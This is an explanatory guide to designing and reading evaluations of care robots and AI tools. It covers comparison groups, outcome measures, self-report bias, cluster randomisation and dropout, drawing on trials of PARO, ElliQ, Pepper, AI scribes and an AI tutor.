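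*Therapeutic effects of dog visits in nursing homes for the elderly* (Thodberg, Sørensen and colleagues, 2016) reports a Danish trial that assigned 100 residents to twice-weekly visits for six weeks from a person who brought a dog, a PARO or a soft toy cat. Residents' depression scores fell over the period, and the type of visit made no difference. The improvement may have come from the visitor's company. But every resident got a visitor, so the trial can only compare the three companions and cannot show that any of them did residents good. The dog's only advantage was longer sleep in the third week, at about 610 minutes compared with 498 for PARO and 540 for the toy cat, and this difference had disappeared by the sixth week.

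Before the Australian trial, Kidd and colleagues had compared PARO switched on and switched off in a 2006 study in two nursing homes. Residents interacted more when the seal was on, especially if staff or researchers joined in. Because other people were present, the study tested what the robotics add to a social occasion, whereas Moyle and colleagues tested what they add for a resident left alone with the seal. The two results are compatible, but Kidd's is more relevant to a home that plans group sessions.

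The comparison object has to match the robot in everything except the feature being tested. *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly People with Mild/Moderate Dementia* compared PARO, a robotic seal, with a stuffed lion. A resident who prefers PARO may like its movement or may simply prefer seals to lions. Comparing the robot with the same robot switched off avoids this problem, as in the laboratory study of healthy adults described earlier.

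### Other activities and a live dog

An active comparison can also be something a home might offer instead of the robot. Moyle, Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring the effect of companion robots on emotional expression in older adults*, ran a pilot in which 18 residents with mid- to late-stage dementia took part in both PARO sessions and an interactive reading group. The pilot used a crossover design, in which the order is random and each person serves as their own comparison. PARO did better than the reading group on quality of life, by a moderate to large amount, and on pleasure. This result looks far more favorable to the robot than the later trial's. But the sample was very small, and reading is hard for people at that stage of dementia, so the reading group may have been a weak comparison.

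A New Zealand trial summarised in *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* compared PARO with crafts, films or bingo. PARO had no main effect on quality of life, though depression and loneliness fell slightly. Residents also touched and talked to the robot more than they did the home's dog.

*Social robots in advanced dementia* describes a trial by Madrid researchers who tried to vary only the tool used in therapy. Therapists ran 30- to 40-minute sessions twice a week for three months, with the same structure and exercises in every group. In the second year, 42 residents had sessions with PARO, which wore a vest carrying flash cards and other materials, 36 had a trained Labrador in the same role, and 32 had the therapist with the usual materials. Most measures showed no difference. On a quality-of-life scale where higher scores are worse, the PARO group worsened from 25.4 to 26.8,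 while the group with no robot or dog improved from 27.7 to 24.7. The researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made, and they warn that some of their significant results may be false positives, so the trial is weak evidence that PARO does harm. It is better evidence that adding a robot or a dog to a good therapy session makes little difference. This is consistent with the small benefits in Australia, where the robot was used during 15 minutes that would otherwise have been empty.

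A later Danish study shows how to separate the effects of a package's parts. Thodberg, Videbech and colleagues (2021), in *Dog visits in nursing homes*, assigned 174 residents to visits with a dog, visits with a dog and an activity, or visits with the activity and no dog. Comparing the first two groups gives the effect of adding the activity, and comparing the last two gives the effect of adding the dog. The same design would work for a robot and a facilitator, or for an AI agent and the training that comes with it.

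### Is a toy an unfair rival?

A supporter of care robots could object that comparing PARO with a soft toy is unfair. Care homes don't normally bring each resident a soft toy three times a week, so a home deciding whether to use PARO is choosing between PARO and usual care. And if the toy does some good, subtracting its effect can make a helpful robot look useless.

The last point is correct, and it is why a trial should include a usual-care group. The difference between PARO and the toy should never be reported as PARO's whole effect, but it is the effect a home gets for the extra money. If the trial shows that residents are calmer with something to hold than with nothing, managers can buy soft toys right away. Moyle and colleagues conclude roughly this, and suggest that a soft toy may be enough where resources are limited. They also say that PARO should not replace staff time.

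Their conclusion about soft toys goes a little further than their data. The "toy" was a disabled PARO, as heavy as a newborn baby, and an ordinary plush animal may be less satisfying to hold. The trial also did not show that the toy and the robot are equally good. To show that, researchers have to decide in advance how much worse the cheaper option may be, then find that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. For filmed agitation, the interval includes both no benefit from the robotics and a benefit of up to 4.2 points, which is more than PARO's entire advantage over usual care. The researchers had chosen a sample size to detect a 25% reduction in agitation, or seven to eight points on the staff scale, where residents began at about 30. A robot could be worth having over a toy with a much smaller advantage than that.

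The objection about delivery is harder to answer. Perhaps staff would keep fetching a robot because it interests them, but leave a toy in a basket. The robot would do more good in practice even if residents benefited equally from either one when they had it. Or staff might hand out toys freely because nobody worries about breaking one, while the robot stays locked in the office, as happened in Denmark. The Australian trial can't settle this because research assistants always brought the robots and toys to residents. Another trial could settle it by giving some homes robots and others toys, and letting staff use them as they liked.

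### Four comparisons for an AI agent

A company considering an agent to answer customers' emails could compare the agent with the way staff work now, simpler software, the previous model or more staff time.

Comparing the system with current work shows whether the whole arrangement, including the training, the new procedures and the manager's enthusiasm, is an improvement. But the control group rarely works without any AI. Some employees will use a chatbot on their own phones, so the evaluator has to record what they use. If half the control group already uses one, the trial measures what the official agent adds to unofficial chatbots.

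Simpler software, such as templates or a good search box, is the closest equivalent to the plush toy. If the agent saves an hour a day and templates save 50 minutes, most of the benefit comes from having standard replies ready. An evaluator can also build a switched-off version of the agent that keeps its screen and buttons but returns fixed text. Users will soon notice the difference, just as a resident may notice that a switched-off seal does not blink.

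Comparing a new model with the previous one takes little effort, because software can randomly assign each task to one or the other. The comparison can help a company that already pays for an agent decide whether to upgrade, but it can't show that the company should have an agent at all.

Evaluators are more likely to forget the comparison with extra staff time than any other. The money spent on an agent and its supervision could instead pay for some extra hours of human work. No group in the Australian trial got 15 minutes of conversation with a care assistant, so its results can't show whether PARO is better than human company.

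A trial needs more people when it compares the system with a stronger alternative. By a common rule of thumb, a trial that assigns individuals to two groups needs about 16 ÷ d² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. If the agent's effect compared with current work is 0.4, the trial needs 100 people per group. If simpler software achieves half of that effect, a trial comparing the agent with that software has to detect a difference of 0.2, which takes 400 per group. Randomising whole teams or homes raises the number further, as a later section explains.

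### An AI tutor against hints and human tutors

A 2025 field experiment in English mathematics teaching would be easy to misreport if it had used only one of its comparisons.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM Team at Google and the teaching platform Eedi, describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform gave either a pre-written hint about that mistake or a chat with a tutor. The trial randomly assigned pupils to hints or tutoring, then randomly assigned each tutoring session to a person or to LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted before the pupil saw it.

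| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any of the follow-up questions right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

On the second attempt, LearnLM's advantage was 27.6 percentage points over hints and 1.8 over human tutors. Nearly all of the advantage over hints came from having a conversation with a tutor, whether human or AI. Hints were still a reasonable comparison, since they are part of the platform's normal service and address the pupil's actual mistake.

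LearnLM was 5.5 points ahead of human tutors on the next unit, which is a better test of learning. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, and the team estimates a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better, so the advantage is likely but not established.

Neither comparison tests the model on its own. Supervisors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, most often because it kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. By the team's figures, they edited about one message in nine for this reason. Without a supervisor, pupils would have received those messages as drafted, and some might have given up. Testing this would have required a group using LearnLM alone, which the team avoided for safety. The comparison with human tutors therefore shows what the drafts add to a tutor's work, but not that a school could do without the tutor.

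### Two AI scribes

AI scribes record a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft the visit note, which the doctor then edits. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* reports a trial of them at the University of California, Los Angeles. The lead author called it the first randomised trial to rigorously test whether scribes deliver on their promise, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

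*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) compared two AI scribes, Nabla and Microsoft's DAX Copilot, with doctors' usual way of writing notes. Each of 238 doctors was assigned to one of the three for two months. Compared with usual practice, writing time fell by 9.5% with Nabla (95% interval 1.8% to 17.2%) and by 1.7% with DAX (95% interval from a 9.4% fall to a 5.9% rise). Doctors used each scribe in about a third of visits, so these figures measure the effect of being offered a scribe. The effect on a note written with one could be larger.

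Showing that Nabla is the better product requires comparing the two directly, as with PARO and the toy. A rough calculation from the published intervals, assuming groups of equal size and spread, puts Nabla about 8 percentage points ahead, with an interval from about 0 to 15. This suggests that Nabla is better, but a hospital choosing between the two would want firmer evidence.

The main question in *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) was how two scribes compared with each other. In a crossover trial, 160 clinicians at a US academic medical centre tried both. One product saved 3.19 more minutes of note-writing a day than the other (95% interval 1.50 to 4.87) and scored 0.6 points higher for satisfaction on a seven-point scale. The difference in burnout was not meaningful.

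Chowdhury and colleagues also conclude that both scribes reduced burnout, but the evidence for this is weaker because every clinician had a scribe, just as every Danish resident had a visitor. The researchers could have checked this conclusion by asking a third group of volunteers to wait a few months for their scribe.

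## Choosing outcomes and checking that they measure what matters

In the crossover trial of two AI scribes, one product saved clinicians more time than the other, but burnout was about the same with both. If the trial had measured only time, a hospital that wanted to reduce burnout could have paid extra for the faster scribe without reducing burnout any further. The choice of outcome can change a trial's conclusion as much as the choice of comparison group. Evaluators also have to check that their measures are close to what the buyer wants to change.

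### From exposure to use of care

A social robot can improve a resident's life only through several steps. The resident first spends time with the robot (exposure), then looks at it, touches it or talks to it (engagement). Engagement may lift the resident's mood for a few minutes. If that happens often enough, wellbeing may improve over weeks or months, with less loneliness, depression or agitation. Finally, the resident may use less care, such as medication, staff time or hospital visits. An assistive robot can skip some of these steps. For example, a lifting device may prevent back injuries even if nobody enjoys using it.

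An effect on one measure may not show up on another. In the Australian PARO trial, agitation observed on video fell slightly compared with usual care, but the staff's two-week ratings showed no clear difference.

The early outcomes are the easiest to measure. A researcher can film engagement in an afternoon, but a study of hospital visits needs many residents and many months. *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. Of its 20 studies, six measured only social participation, and only seven reported whether effects lasted. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, looked for studies of cost-effectiveness and sustained use and found none rigorous enough to combine. There are exceptions, such as a 2018 study listed in *Increasing efficiency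 and well-being?*, a review of claims that care devices benefit both staff and users. In that study, a robot called iRobi improved adherence to medication and therapy, with a net saving.

*From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, a review of reviews, reports a meta-analysis by Ong and colleagues that covers several steps in the chain of outcomes. Across 14 studies, robots improved social interaction by 0.49 standard deviations and positive mood by 0.43. The effects on depression (0.05) and quality of life (0.09) were close to zero. But the effects do not shrink steadily along the chain. Agitation improved by 0.38, and medication use changed by 0.50, probably downwards (the printed figures seem to have lost their minus signs). So an evaluator cannot assume that a robot that raises a resident's mood will relieve depression, or that one with no effect on depression is useless.

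### Nadine and the bingo sessions

A proxy measure is something easy to record that stands in for the outcome of interest. Mishra, Tulsulkar and colleagues (2021), in *Does elderly enjoy playing Bingo with a robot?*, used three at a nursing home in Singapore. Nadine, a seated humanoid robot with lifelike skin and hair, hosted bingo for 29 residents. It called the numbers in English and Mandarin, displayed them on a television and applauded the winners. Five cameras recorded 24 of these sessions and two that care staff hosted. Software scored how much residents smiled, how much they moved and how much staff moved.

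The staff-movement score averaged 0.181 with Nadine and 0.288 without, a difference of 0.107 (95% interval 0.010 to 0.204). Mishra and colleagues concluded that staff had less work to do when Nadine was there.

The score can't support that conclusion. When staff hosted the game, they walked from table to table announcing each number, and used a small whiteboard for residents with poor hearing. Nadine stayed in its seat and used the television, so there would have been less movement even if the staff were just as busy. Care staff also monitored every session. Someone who stands beside the robot for an hour adds almost nothing to the score, but the home still pays for that hour. The cameras also don't capture any time staff spend preparing the robot beforehand. The paper describes the score in two ways, as the movement of care staff and as overall movement in the room. An observer who recorded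 who was present, what they were doing and for how long would have produced better evidence than the five cameras.

The other two proxies also have problems. The average smile score nearly doubled, from 0.010 to 0.019, but both figures are tiny on a scale from 0 to 1. The software had learned to recognise smiles from celebrity photographs, and the researchers do not report checking its scores against human judgements of the residents' faces. Residents also moved less with Nadine, which the researchers interpret as calm, but in a game of bingo it could equally mean boredom. If either a rise or a fall in a measure could be read as an improvement, the evaluator has to say before the trial which one counts.

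The researchers also treated each camera's footage as a separate observation. Their published statistics imply that they compared 65 videos, about eight of which came from the two staff-run sessions. Those eight videos contain much less information than videos of eight different sessions would. If residents happened to be tired on one of the two days, every video from that day would have shown the same tired residents.

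### New York's loneliness figures

Asking people how they feel avoids having to guess from video, but their answers depend on who asks and how. ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, is a talking tabletop robot for older people. It starts conversations, suggests games and music, and gives reminders. New York's State Office for the Aging provides it to people in their own homes. By September 2023, more than 300 people had received one, and the agency planned to distribute 834, according to Fortune (2023).

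In August 2023 the agency announced that the rollout had shown a "95% reduction in loneliness", and its acting director, Greg Olsen, repeated the figure to the radio station WAMC (2023). According to the University of Texas Medical Branch, or UTMB (2026), Intuition Robotics gives 95% as the share of participants who reported less loneliness. That share counts someone who is slightly less lonely the same as someone who is no longer lonely, whereas the agency's wording suggests that loneliness had almost disappeared.

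*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) is a peer-reviewed account. Some of the researchers worked for Intuition Robotics. The New York figure came from 107 people who had kept the robot for at least 30 days. An earlier survey, partly of the same people, covered several ElliQ programmes. Of 278 users approached, 173 replied, and 80% of those agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them.

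Of the 173 people who replied, 80%, or about 138, said they felt less lonely. Among everyone approached, the share could be anywhere from 50%, if none of the 105 people who did not reply felt less lonely, to 87%, if all of them did. It is probably below 80%, because people who replied had used ElliQ on more days than those who did not. None of these figures include people who gave up on ElliQ in the first month.

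The robot itself asked the survey questions. Broadbent and colleagues report that many people who tested an early version considered it a friend, and people may be reluctant to tell a friend that spending time together makes no difference. To answer the question, users also had to judge both whether their loneliness had changed and whether the robot had caused the change. A better method is to have someone outside the programme ask the same questions about loneliness before the robot arrives and again later.

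Without a comparison group, even that would not show that ElliQ was responsible. People often join a programme when they are at their loneliest, and many would feel somewhat better a few months later anyway. New York was distributing its robots over two years, so the agency could have drawn lots to decide who got one first and used the people still waiting as the comparison group.

Some users value the robot. A widow told Fortune that she wondered whether she could have got through her months of grief without it. When she fell at home, ElliQ detected her call and phoned a neighbour. The survey is reasonable evidence that people who kept the robot liked having it, but it cannot show how much less lonely they became. Broadbent and colleagues call for randomised trials. The New York programme also screened out people with dementia, so the results may not apply to care homes, where many residents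 have it.

### A validated scale with no clear result

*Benefits and problems of health-care robots in aged care settings* (Broadbent, Kerse and colleagues, 2016) reports an earlier New Zealand study, led by Broadbent, that had a stronger design. The researchers put six robots in lounges and staff rooms for 12 weeks to provide entertainment, communication and health monitoring. They followed 53 residents and 53 staff, and compared the settings with robots to others without them.

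One outcome was the score on the Geriatric Depression Scale, which is validated, meaning researchers had already tested how well its scores reflect depression. Scores fell by 0.7 points with the robots and 0.4 without them, according to *Artificial intelligence for older people receiving long-term care*. The only resident or staff outcome that differed significantly between the groups was job satisfaction, which rose significantly only in the group without robots.

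That exception may well be due to chance. If a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes and the robot affects none of them, there is a 64% probability (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one looks significant. The researchers also did not assign the groups at random, so staff in the control group may have had some other reason to become happier at work.

The depression result does not rule out a benefit that a home might care about. In a PARO trial listed in the same review, changes in depression scores had a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. If the New Zealand scores varied as much and the 53 residents were split evenly, the 95% interval for the robots' effect would run from a benefit of about 2.1 points to a harm of about 1.5.

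A valid measure of depression may also be the wrong measure for these robots. Residents could walk past a robot in the lounge without using it, and a health check is unlikely to relieve depression in those who did use it. Time saved on health checks, or the number of checks that staff missed, would have been closer to what the robots did. Broadbent and colleagues conclude that there were no major benefits or problems, and recommend more specific outcome measures and a stronger operational role for the robots. A record of how long each resident spent with a robot could also have shown whether residents ignored the robots or used them without benefit.

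### What the pooled reviews find

Combining trials can reveal an effect that each trial is too small to detect. In *The Effectiveness of Social Robots for Older Adults* (2019), Pu, Moyle and colleagues reviewed randomised trials published up to September 2017. They concluded that robots had potential but that there were too few high-quality studies. Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021) report in *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* that the review covered nine trials and that its pooled results were non-significant.

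They say the same of a 2019 review of robot pets by Abbott and colleagues. MobiHealthNews' *Robopets can reduce loneliness, increase wellness among seniors who engage with them* reports one exception, a significant reduction in agitation. The pooled result for loneliness was not significant, so the headline's claim about it came mainly from interviews and observation.

The June 2026 meta-analysis by Kim and Jeon includes 34 reports of randomised trials with 2,476 participants. It rates the certainty of the evidence with GRADE, a standard scheme that runs from high to very low. It also gives prediction intervals, which show where the true effect in a new setting is likely to fall, rather than the average effect. In the table, positive numbers favour the robot.

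| Outcome | Trials | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) | 95% prediction interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 | 0.44 (0.03 to 0.84) | −0.42 to 1.30 | Low |
| Agitation | 4 | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.71) | −0.26 to 0.89 | Very low |
| Depression | 7 | 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.49) | −0.36 to 0.76 | Very low |
| Quality of life | 5 | 0.15 (−0.41 to 0.71) | −0.86 to 1.16 | Very low |

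The only statistically significant result was for neuropsychiatric symptoms, which include agitation, anxiety, delusions and apathy. When Kim and Jeon left out one trial at a time, that result stopped being significant in five of the six cases. All the prediction intervals include zero, so a home can't count on a benefit even where the average looks good.

The agitation estimate is close to the 0.38 that Ong and colleagues found, although theirs was significant. Kim and Jeon used a more cautious method, which usually gives wider intervals when there are few trials. Together, the reviews suggest that robots may reduce agitation a little. The evidence for depression and quality of life is weaker. *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia*, a 2025 meta-analysis, also found no significant effect on either. Its estimates were a 0.20 reduction in depression (95% interval from a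 0.54 reduction to a 0.15 increase) and a 0.05 gain in quality of life (−0.30 to 0.41).

A single label in such tables can cover very different measures. Kim and Jeon's agitation result includes an anxiety scale, their quality-of-life result includes a frailty questionnaire, and their depression result includes ratings of children's emotional problems, because the review covers children as well as older people. Someone choosing an outcome for a new trial should look up the scales behind a pooled estimate before using it to plan the sample size.

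Kim and Jeon did not pool results on loneliness. In *Wired for companionship*, Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025) combined 19 studies with 1,083 participants and found a reduction in loneliness of 0.59 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.92), which they call large. Their definition of a social robot was broad enough to include Amazon's Alexa. Eleven of the studies had no control group, and the pattern of results suggested that small studies with disappointing findings were missing. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash argue that robots are unlikely to make people much lonelier, so studies showing harm might not exist. But leaving out unpublished studies that found no effect would also make the average look too good.

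The eight controlled studies showed an even larger reduction, of 0.88, which Mehrabi and Ghezelbash take as a sign that rigorous testing reveals stronger effects. But the estimate is very uncertain. Its printed interval, −1.71 to 0.042, includes zero, although the reported p-value of 0.042 implies that it should not. The upper limit is probably missing a minus sign, in which case the interval only just excludes zero. The controlled studies also varied enormously. An exceptionally large effect came from a Turkish hospital study of a robotic cat, which had 18 people in each group and supplied four of the 20 estimates.

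*Digital bridges to social connection* separates robot pets from talking robots. In two studies of robot pets, loneliness fell by 1.17 (95% interval 0.11 to 2.24). In two studies of conversational robots, it fell by 0.08 (interval from a reduction of 0.64 to an increase of 0.48). One of those two studies involved younger people with mental health problems, so this is weak evidence about a product like ElliQ. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* is more favourable, with an average improvement in loneliness of 0.35 across ten studies of older people. But that figure appears to be a before-and-after change, so it has the same weakness as the New York survey.

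### Developers who thought they were faster

Self-reports can also mislead evaluators of AI systems, even when the users are experts with no reason to be polite. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran with 16 experienced software developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from large projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

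Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 39%.

This result applies to early-2025 tools used by experts in familiar code. AI agents have improved a lot since, and METR has redesigned the study, so the 19% is not good evidence about current agents. The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is still useful to an evaluator. METR calculated the slowdown from times that the developers themselves had reported for each task. They could report how long a task had taken, but they misjudged how long it would have taken without AI. The ElliQ survey also asked people to compare their experience with one they had not had.

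People will not always misjudge the effect so badly. A user will notice if an agent finishes a day's work in ten minutes. Self-report is riskiest when the true effect is modest, or when the system replaces tedious work with waiting and checking that feels easier but takes as long. A manager can still use a survey to learn whether staff want to keep an agent, but needs timed tasks with and without it to find out whether it saves time.

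### Two models with the same benchmark score

A benchmark score is a proxy for usefulness at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) tested that proxy on tasks from its own work as a research organisation. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. But when Epoch graded their work by hand against the standard it expects of employees, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

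The conclusion also depends on where the evaluator sets the threshold. None of the six models tested fully met Epoch's standard on any task, although Fable's average of 82% sounds close to a good employee's work. Two Claude models met the lower standard of a contractor's work when analysing a data centre. An evaluator who picks the threshold after seeing the results could therefore describe the same models as nearly ready, not ready or already good enough.

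Using a model instead of the human graders would have added another proxy, and the models rated their own output above better human work. Someone who wants to automate grading should first have people grade a sample and check whether the model rates the same answers higher.

Epoch's tasks came from one organisation, so the 17-point gap might be smaller or reversed in a law firm or a hospital. The test also measured the quality of finished work rather than how much more Epoch's staff would get done with either model. Such a test comes closer than a benchmark to the outcome an employer wants, but only a field trial could measure the change in the team's output.

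### Choosing three measures before the trial

An evaluator can prevent many of these problems by choosing one primary outcome, one measure of harm and one measure of burden before the trial starts. The primary outcome decides whether the system worked. In a four-week Japanese trial with 73 people, Murayama and Takase (2025, *Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*) named loneliness as the primary outcome, and depression, psychological wellbeing and how often people laughed as secondary outcomes. If people had laughed more but remained just as lonely, the researchers could have reported the laughter but could not have claimed that the robot worked.

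The choice can follow these steps.

1. Write down the decision that depends on the trial and the change that would justify it. "Residents enjoy the robot" may justify lending it to a lounge for a month, but a home that plans to spend its activities budget on robots needs evidence of lasting wellbeing.
2. Choose the outcome furthest along the chain that the trial can realistically measure. Hospital admissions are too rare for a three-month trial with 60 residents. If the evaluator settles for engagement instead, the conclusion has to be about engagement.
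3. Try to think of ways in which the score could improve while residents' lives do not, or the reverse. For Nadine's movement score, that takes about a minute. If the measure still seems sound, compare it with a better one in a few sessions, for example by having an observer time the staff.
4. Specify the questionnaire or record, the date of measurement, who will do the rating and the smallest difference worth having. The raters should have no stake in the result and, if possible, not know who received the system.
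5. For the harm measure, pick a harm that is plausible and common enough to count. The Australian researchers noticed that some residents became angry because anger was among the emotions they had decided to code. Staff should still report rare, serious harms, but a small trial cannot estimate how often they happen.
6. For the burden measure, count the time of everyone who keeps the system running, including people who do not benefit from it.

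The table applies the steps to a talking robot in residents' rooms and an agent that writes code for a software team.

| | Talking robot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Loneliness score after 12 weeks, from an outside interviewer | Working hours per completed task, including abandoned attempts |
| Harm | Episodes of distress during use or when staff remove the robot | Serious faults found within 60 days in the code it changed |
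| Burden | Staff minutes per resident per week | Colleagues' minutes reviewing and correcting its code |

The evaluator should also decide in advance what to do if the measures disagree. A home might adopt the robot only if loneliness falls by at least the amount chosen in step four, staff spend no more than 20 minutes a week on each resident's robot, and episodes of distress stay below an agreed number. It is better for managers to argue about these limits before anyone knows which ones the robot has met. The evaluator can then date the plan and put it in a public trial registry, so readers can check whether the published outcome is the one the researchers chose at the start.

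## Recruiting homes and people, and handling those who leave

Some people will refuse to take part, and others will fall ill, lose interest or die before the trial ends. Refusals limit whom the results apply to. Losses after researchers assign people to groups can also bias the comparison, because the people who leave one group may differ from those who leave another. In a trial of the humanoid robot Pepper, three-quarters of the residents whom staff put forward had left by the end, nearly all of them before using the robot.

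### Pepper in nine care homes

The trial was part of CARESSES, a project to build robots that adapt their conversation to a person's culture. In 2019 its researchers worked in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. The full version of the robot started with knowledge of English, Indian or Japanese culture, so it might ask an English resident about football. A limited version started without this knowledge and might ask the same resident about sumo wrestling. A third group received usual care.

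Papadopoulos, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *The CARESSES study protocol*, planned to recruit 45 residents, 15 from each of three cultures. Care staff nominated people aged 65 or over who had their own bedroom and seemed well enough. The researchers then went through three rating scales with the staff and excluded anyone with more than mild cognitive impairment, any sign of aggression or a high frailty score.

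Staff nominated 134 residents, and 111 passed this screening. During recruitment the researchers judged that 12 of the 111 were unlikely to qualify, mainly because of memory problems, which left 99. Of these, 45 consented, 35 started and 33 finished. Only three of the 33 were Japanese. The most common reason for refusing was tiredness, which 14 people gave. Five had no interest in the project, three were too busy, three objected to robots in care homes, and three had families who refused.

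The results therefore apply to fairly healthy, energetic residents. Even the 134 had already been selected, since staff put forward only people they expected to qualify. If tired residents benefit less from a talking robot, the average benefit across a whole home would be smaller than in this group.

Residents with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks, for a total of at most 18 hours. After a training session, they used Pepper in their own rooms to chat, play games, listen to music or call relatives, while a researcher and a technician monitored them from outside. The table gives the average scores that Papadopoulos and colleagues report for before and after the two weeks.

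| | Full robot (12 people) | Limited robot (11) | Usual care (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing before (0–100, higher is better) | 83.0 | 74.2 | 82.8 |
| Emotional wellbeing after | 89.3 | 74.9 | 67.6 |
| Loneliness before (8–32, lower is better) | 14.9 | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| Loneliness after | 14.3 | 17.2 | 16.5 |

Emotional wellbeing was significantly better with the full robot than under usual care (p = .019). If the robot made no difference, a difference at least this large would occur in about 2% of such trials. The difference was also significant when the researchers combined the two robot groups (p = .031). Loneliness did not differ significantly.

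About 70% of the difference in wellbeing came from the fall in the usual-care group, and only 30% from the rise among people with the full robot. With ten people in the usual-care group, an average fall of 15.2 points is 152 points in total, so three residents who each lost about 50 could account for all of it. The group's standard deviation rose from 12.7 to 30.0, which supports that explanation. Perhaps a few people fell ill or had bad news that fortnight. The researchers suggest that some residents may instead have been unhappy because they had wanted a robot and saw others get one, which would make Pepper look more beneficial than it was.

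The number of comparisons weakens the claim further. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared the full robot with usual care on 12 scores, and only emotional wellbeing reached significance (p = .019). It would not pass the usual strict correction for 12 tests, which lowers the threshold from .05 to about .004, though that correction is harsher than necessary here because some of the scores overlap. The researchers could have avoided the problem by naming emotional wellbeing as the primary outcome beforehand, but their protocol lists several questionnaires without choosing one. The combined comparison does little to confirm the result, because it reuses the same ten usual-care residents and 12 people with the full robot.

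Papadopoulos and colleagues say the study was too small to have reliable statistical power, and that the results "cautiously" support using such robots alongside existing care. They want larger and longer trials, though collecting even this much data took ten months with two robots in England and two weeks per resident. The results justify another trial but are not strong enough evidence for a home to buy a robot.

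### Why researchers randomise whole homes

CARESSES could assign residents individually because each robot stayed in one person's bedroom, though people without a robot still knew what their neighbours had. In the Australian PARO trial, Moyle and colleagues randomised whole homes so that residents would not come across the robot or toy meant for another group. Staff can also carry habits between groups. A care assistant who has seen one resident settle with something soft to hold may offer a cushion to a resident in another group.

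Randomising homes costs statistical precision because residents of the same home tend to resemble each other. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this likeness as the share of variation in an outcome that lies between homes rather than between people in the same home. With an average of m residents per home, researchers calculate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Dividing the number of residents by the design effect gives the number of independent residents who would provide the same information. The PARO trial had about 14.8 residents per home and an ICC of 0.068 on the staff-rated agitation scale. Its design effect was therefore 1 + 13.8 × 0.068, or about 1.94, so its 415 residents provided as much information as about 214 independent ones. This makes confidence intervals about 1.4 times as wide as they would be with 415 independent residents. Missing forms reduced the information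 further. If we count only the 209 residents with published scores on that scale, the design effect falls to 1.44 because there are fewer people per home, but the sample is then equivalent to only about 145 independent residents.

The ICC depends on the outcome measured as well as on the homes. For agitation on film it was 0.000 in the same trial, so grouping residents by home barely reduced statistical power. One likely reason for the difference from the rating scale is that each home's own staff filled in the scale, and a strict rater makes everyone in a home look more agitated. The film scores were changes from each resident's own earlier behaviour. An evaluator planning a trial should look up the ICC for the exact measure and treat it as a rough figure.

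Adding homes increases a trial's statistical power more than adding residents to each home. With an ICC of 0.068, doubling the residents in the same 28 homes would have given an effective sample size of about 282 independent people, while doubling the number of homes of the same size would have given 428. No home can contribute more than 1 ÷ 0.068, or about 15, independent people, however many residents it enrols. But homes are hard to recruit. Moyle and colleagues assessed 37 and dropped nine that could not supply enough participants. The Japanese trial by Inoue and colleagues had only 12 care units in six group homes. With so few units, one with an unusually good manager could noticeably change the result.

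Cluster trials have another weakness if residents join after their home is assigned to a group. Staff who know a robot is coming may suggest different residents than they would for usual care. Moyle and colleagues guarded against this by hiding the assignment from staff, residents and families until after the baseline measurements.

### Deaths, refusals and unfinished forms

Of the 459 residents who consented to the PARO trial, 44 dropped out before it began. Most of them refused or were unavailable: 13 in the homes assigned to PARO, 14 in the toy homes and five in the usual-care homes. That imbalance should be due to chance in how homes were assigned if residents did not know their group, but if they found out, some may have been avoiding the sessions.

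Over the next 15 weeks, 26 of the 415 remaining residents died: seven in the PARO group, 14 in the toy group and five under usual care. A soft toy is very unlikely to have caused the extra deaths. The toy homes may have had frailer residents, or the difference could be due to chance. The difference still matters for the analysis because the survivors in the toy group may be healthier, relative to where their group started, than the survivors in the other two.

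Researchers planning a longer study should expect to lose more participants. *Living Space Mobility and Liberty Deprivation Measures Among Residents With Dementia* reports that 21% of 336 long-term care residents had left the study within six months. At that rate, a trial that needs 100 residents per group at six months would have to enrol about 127 in each. Residents with dementia were less likely to leave than the others, so excluding them may not improve retention.

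The standard approach is an intention-to-treat analysis, in which researchers analyse everyone in the group to which they were assigned, whether or not they used the system. A resident who pushes PARO away every time is still analysed as part of the PARO group. This preserves the balance created by randomisation and estimates the effect of offering the robot, which is what a manager can decide to do. However, researchers still have to make an assumption about the people they could not measure.

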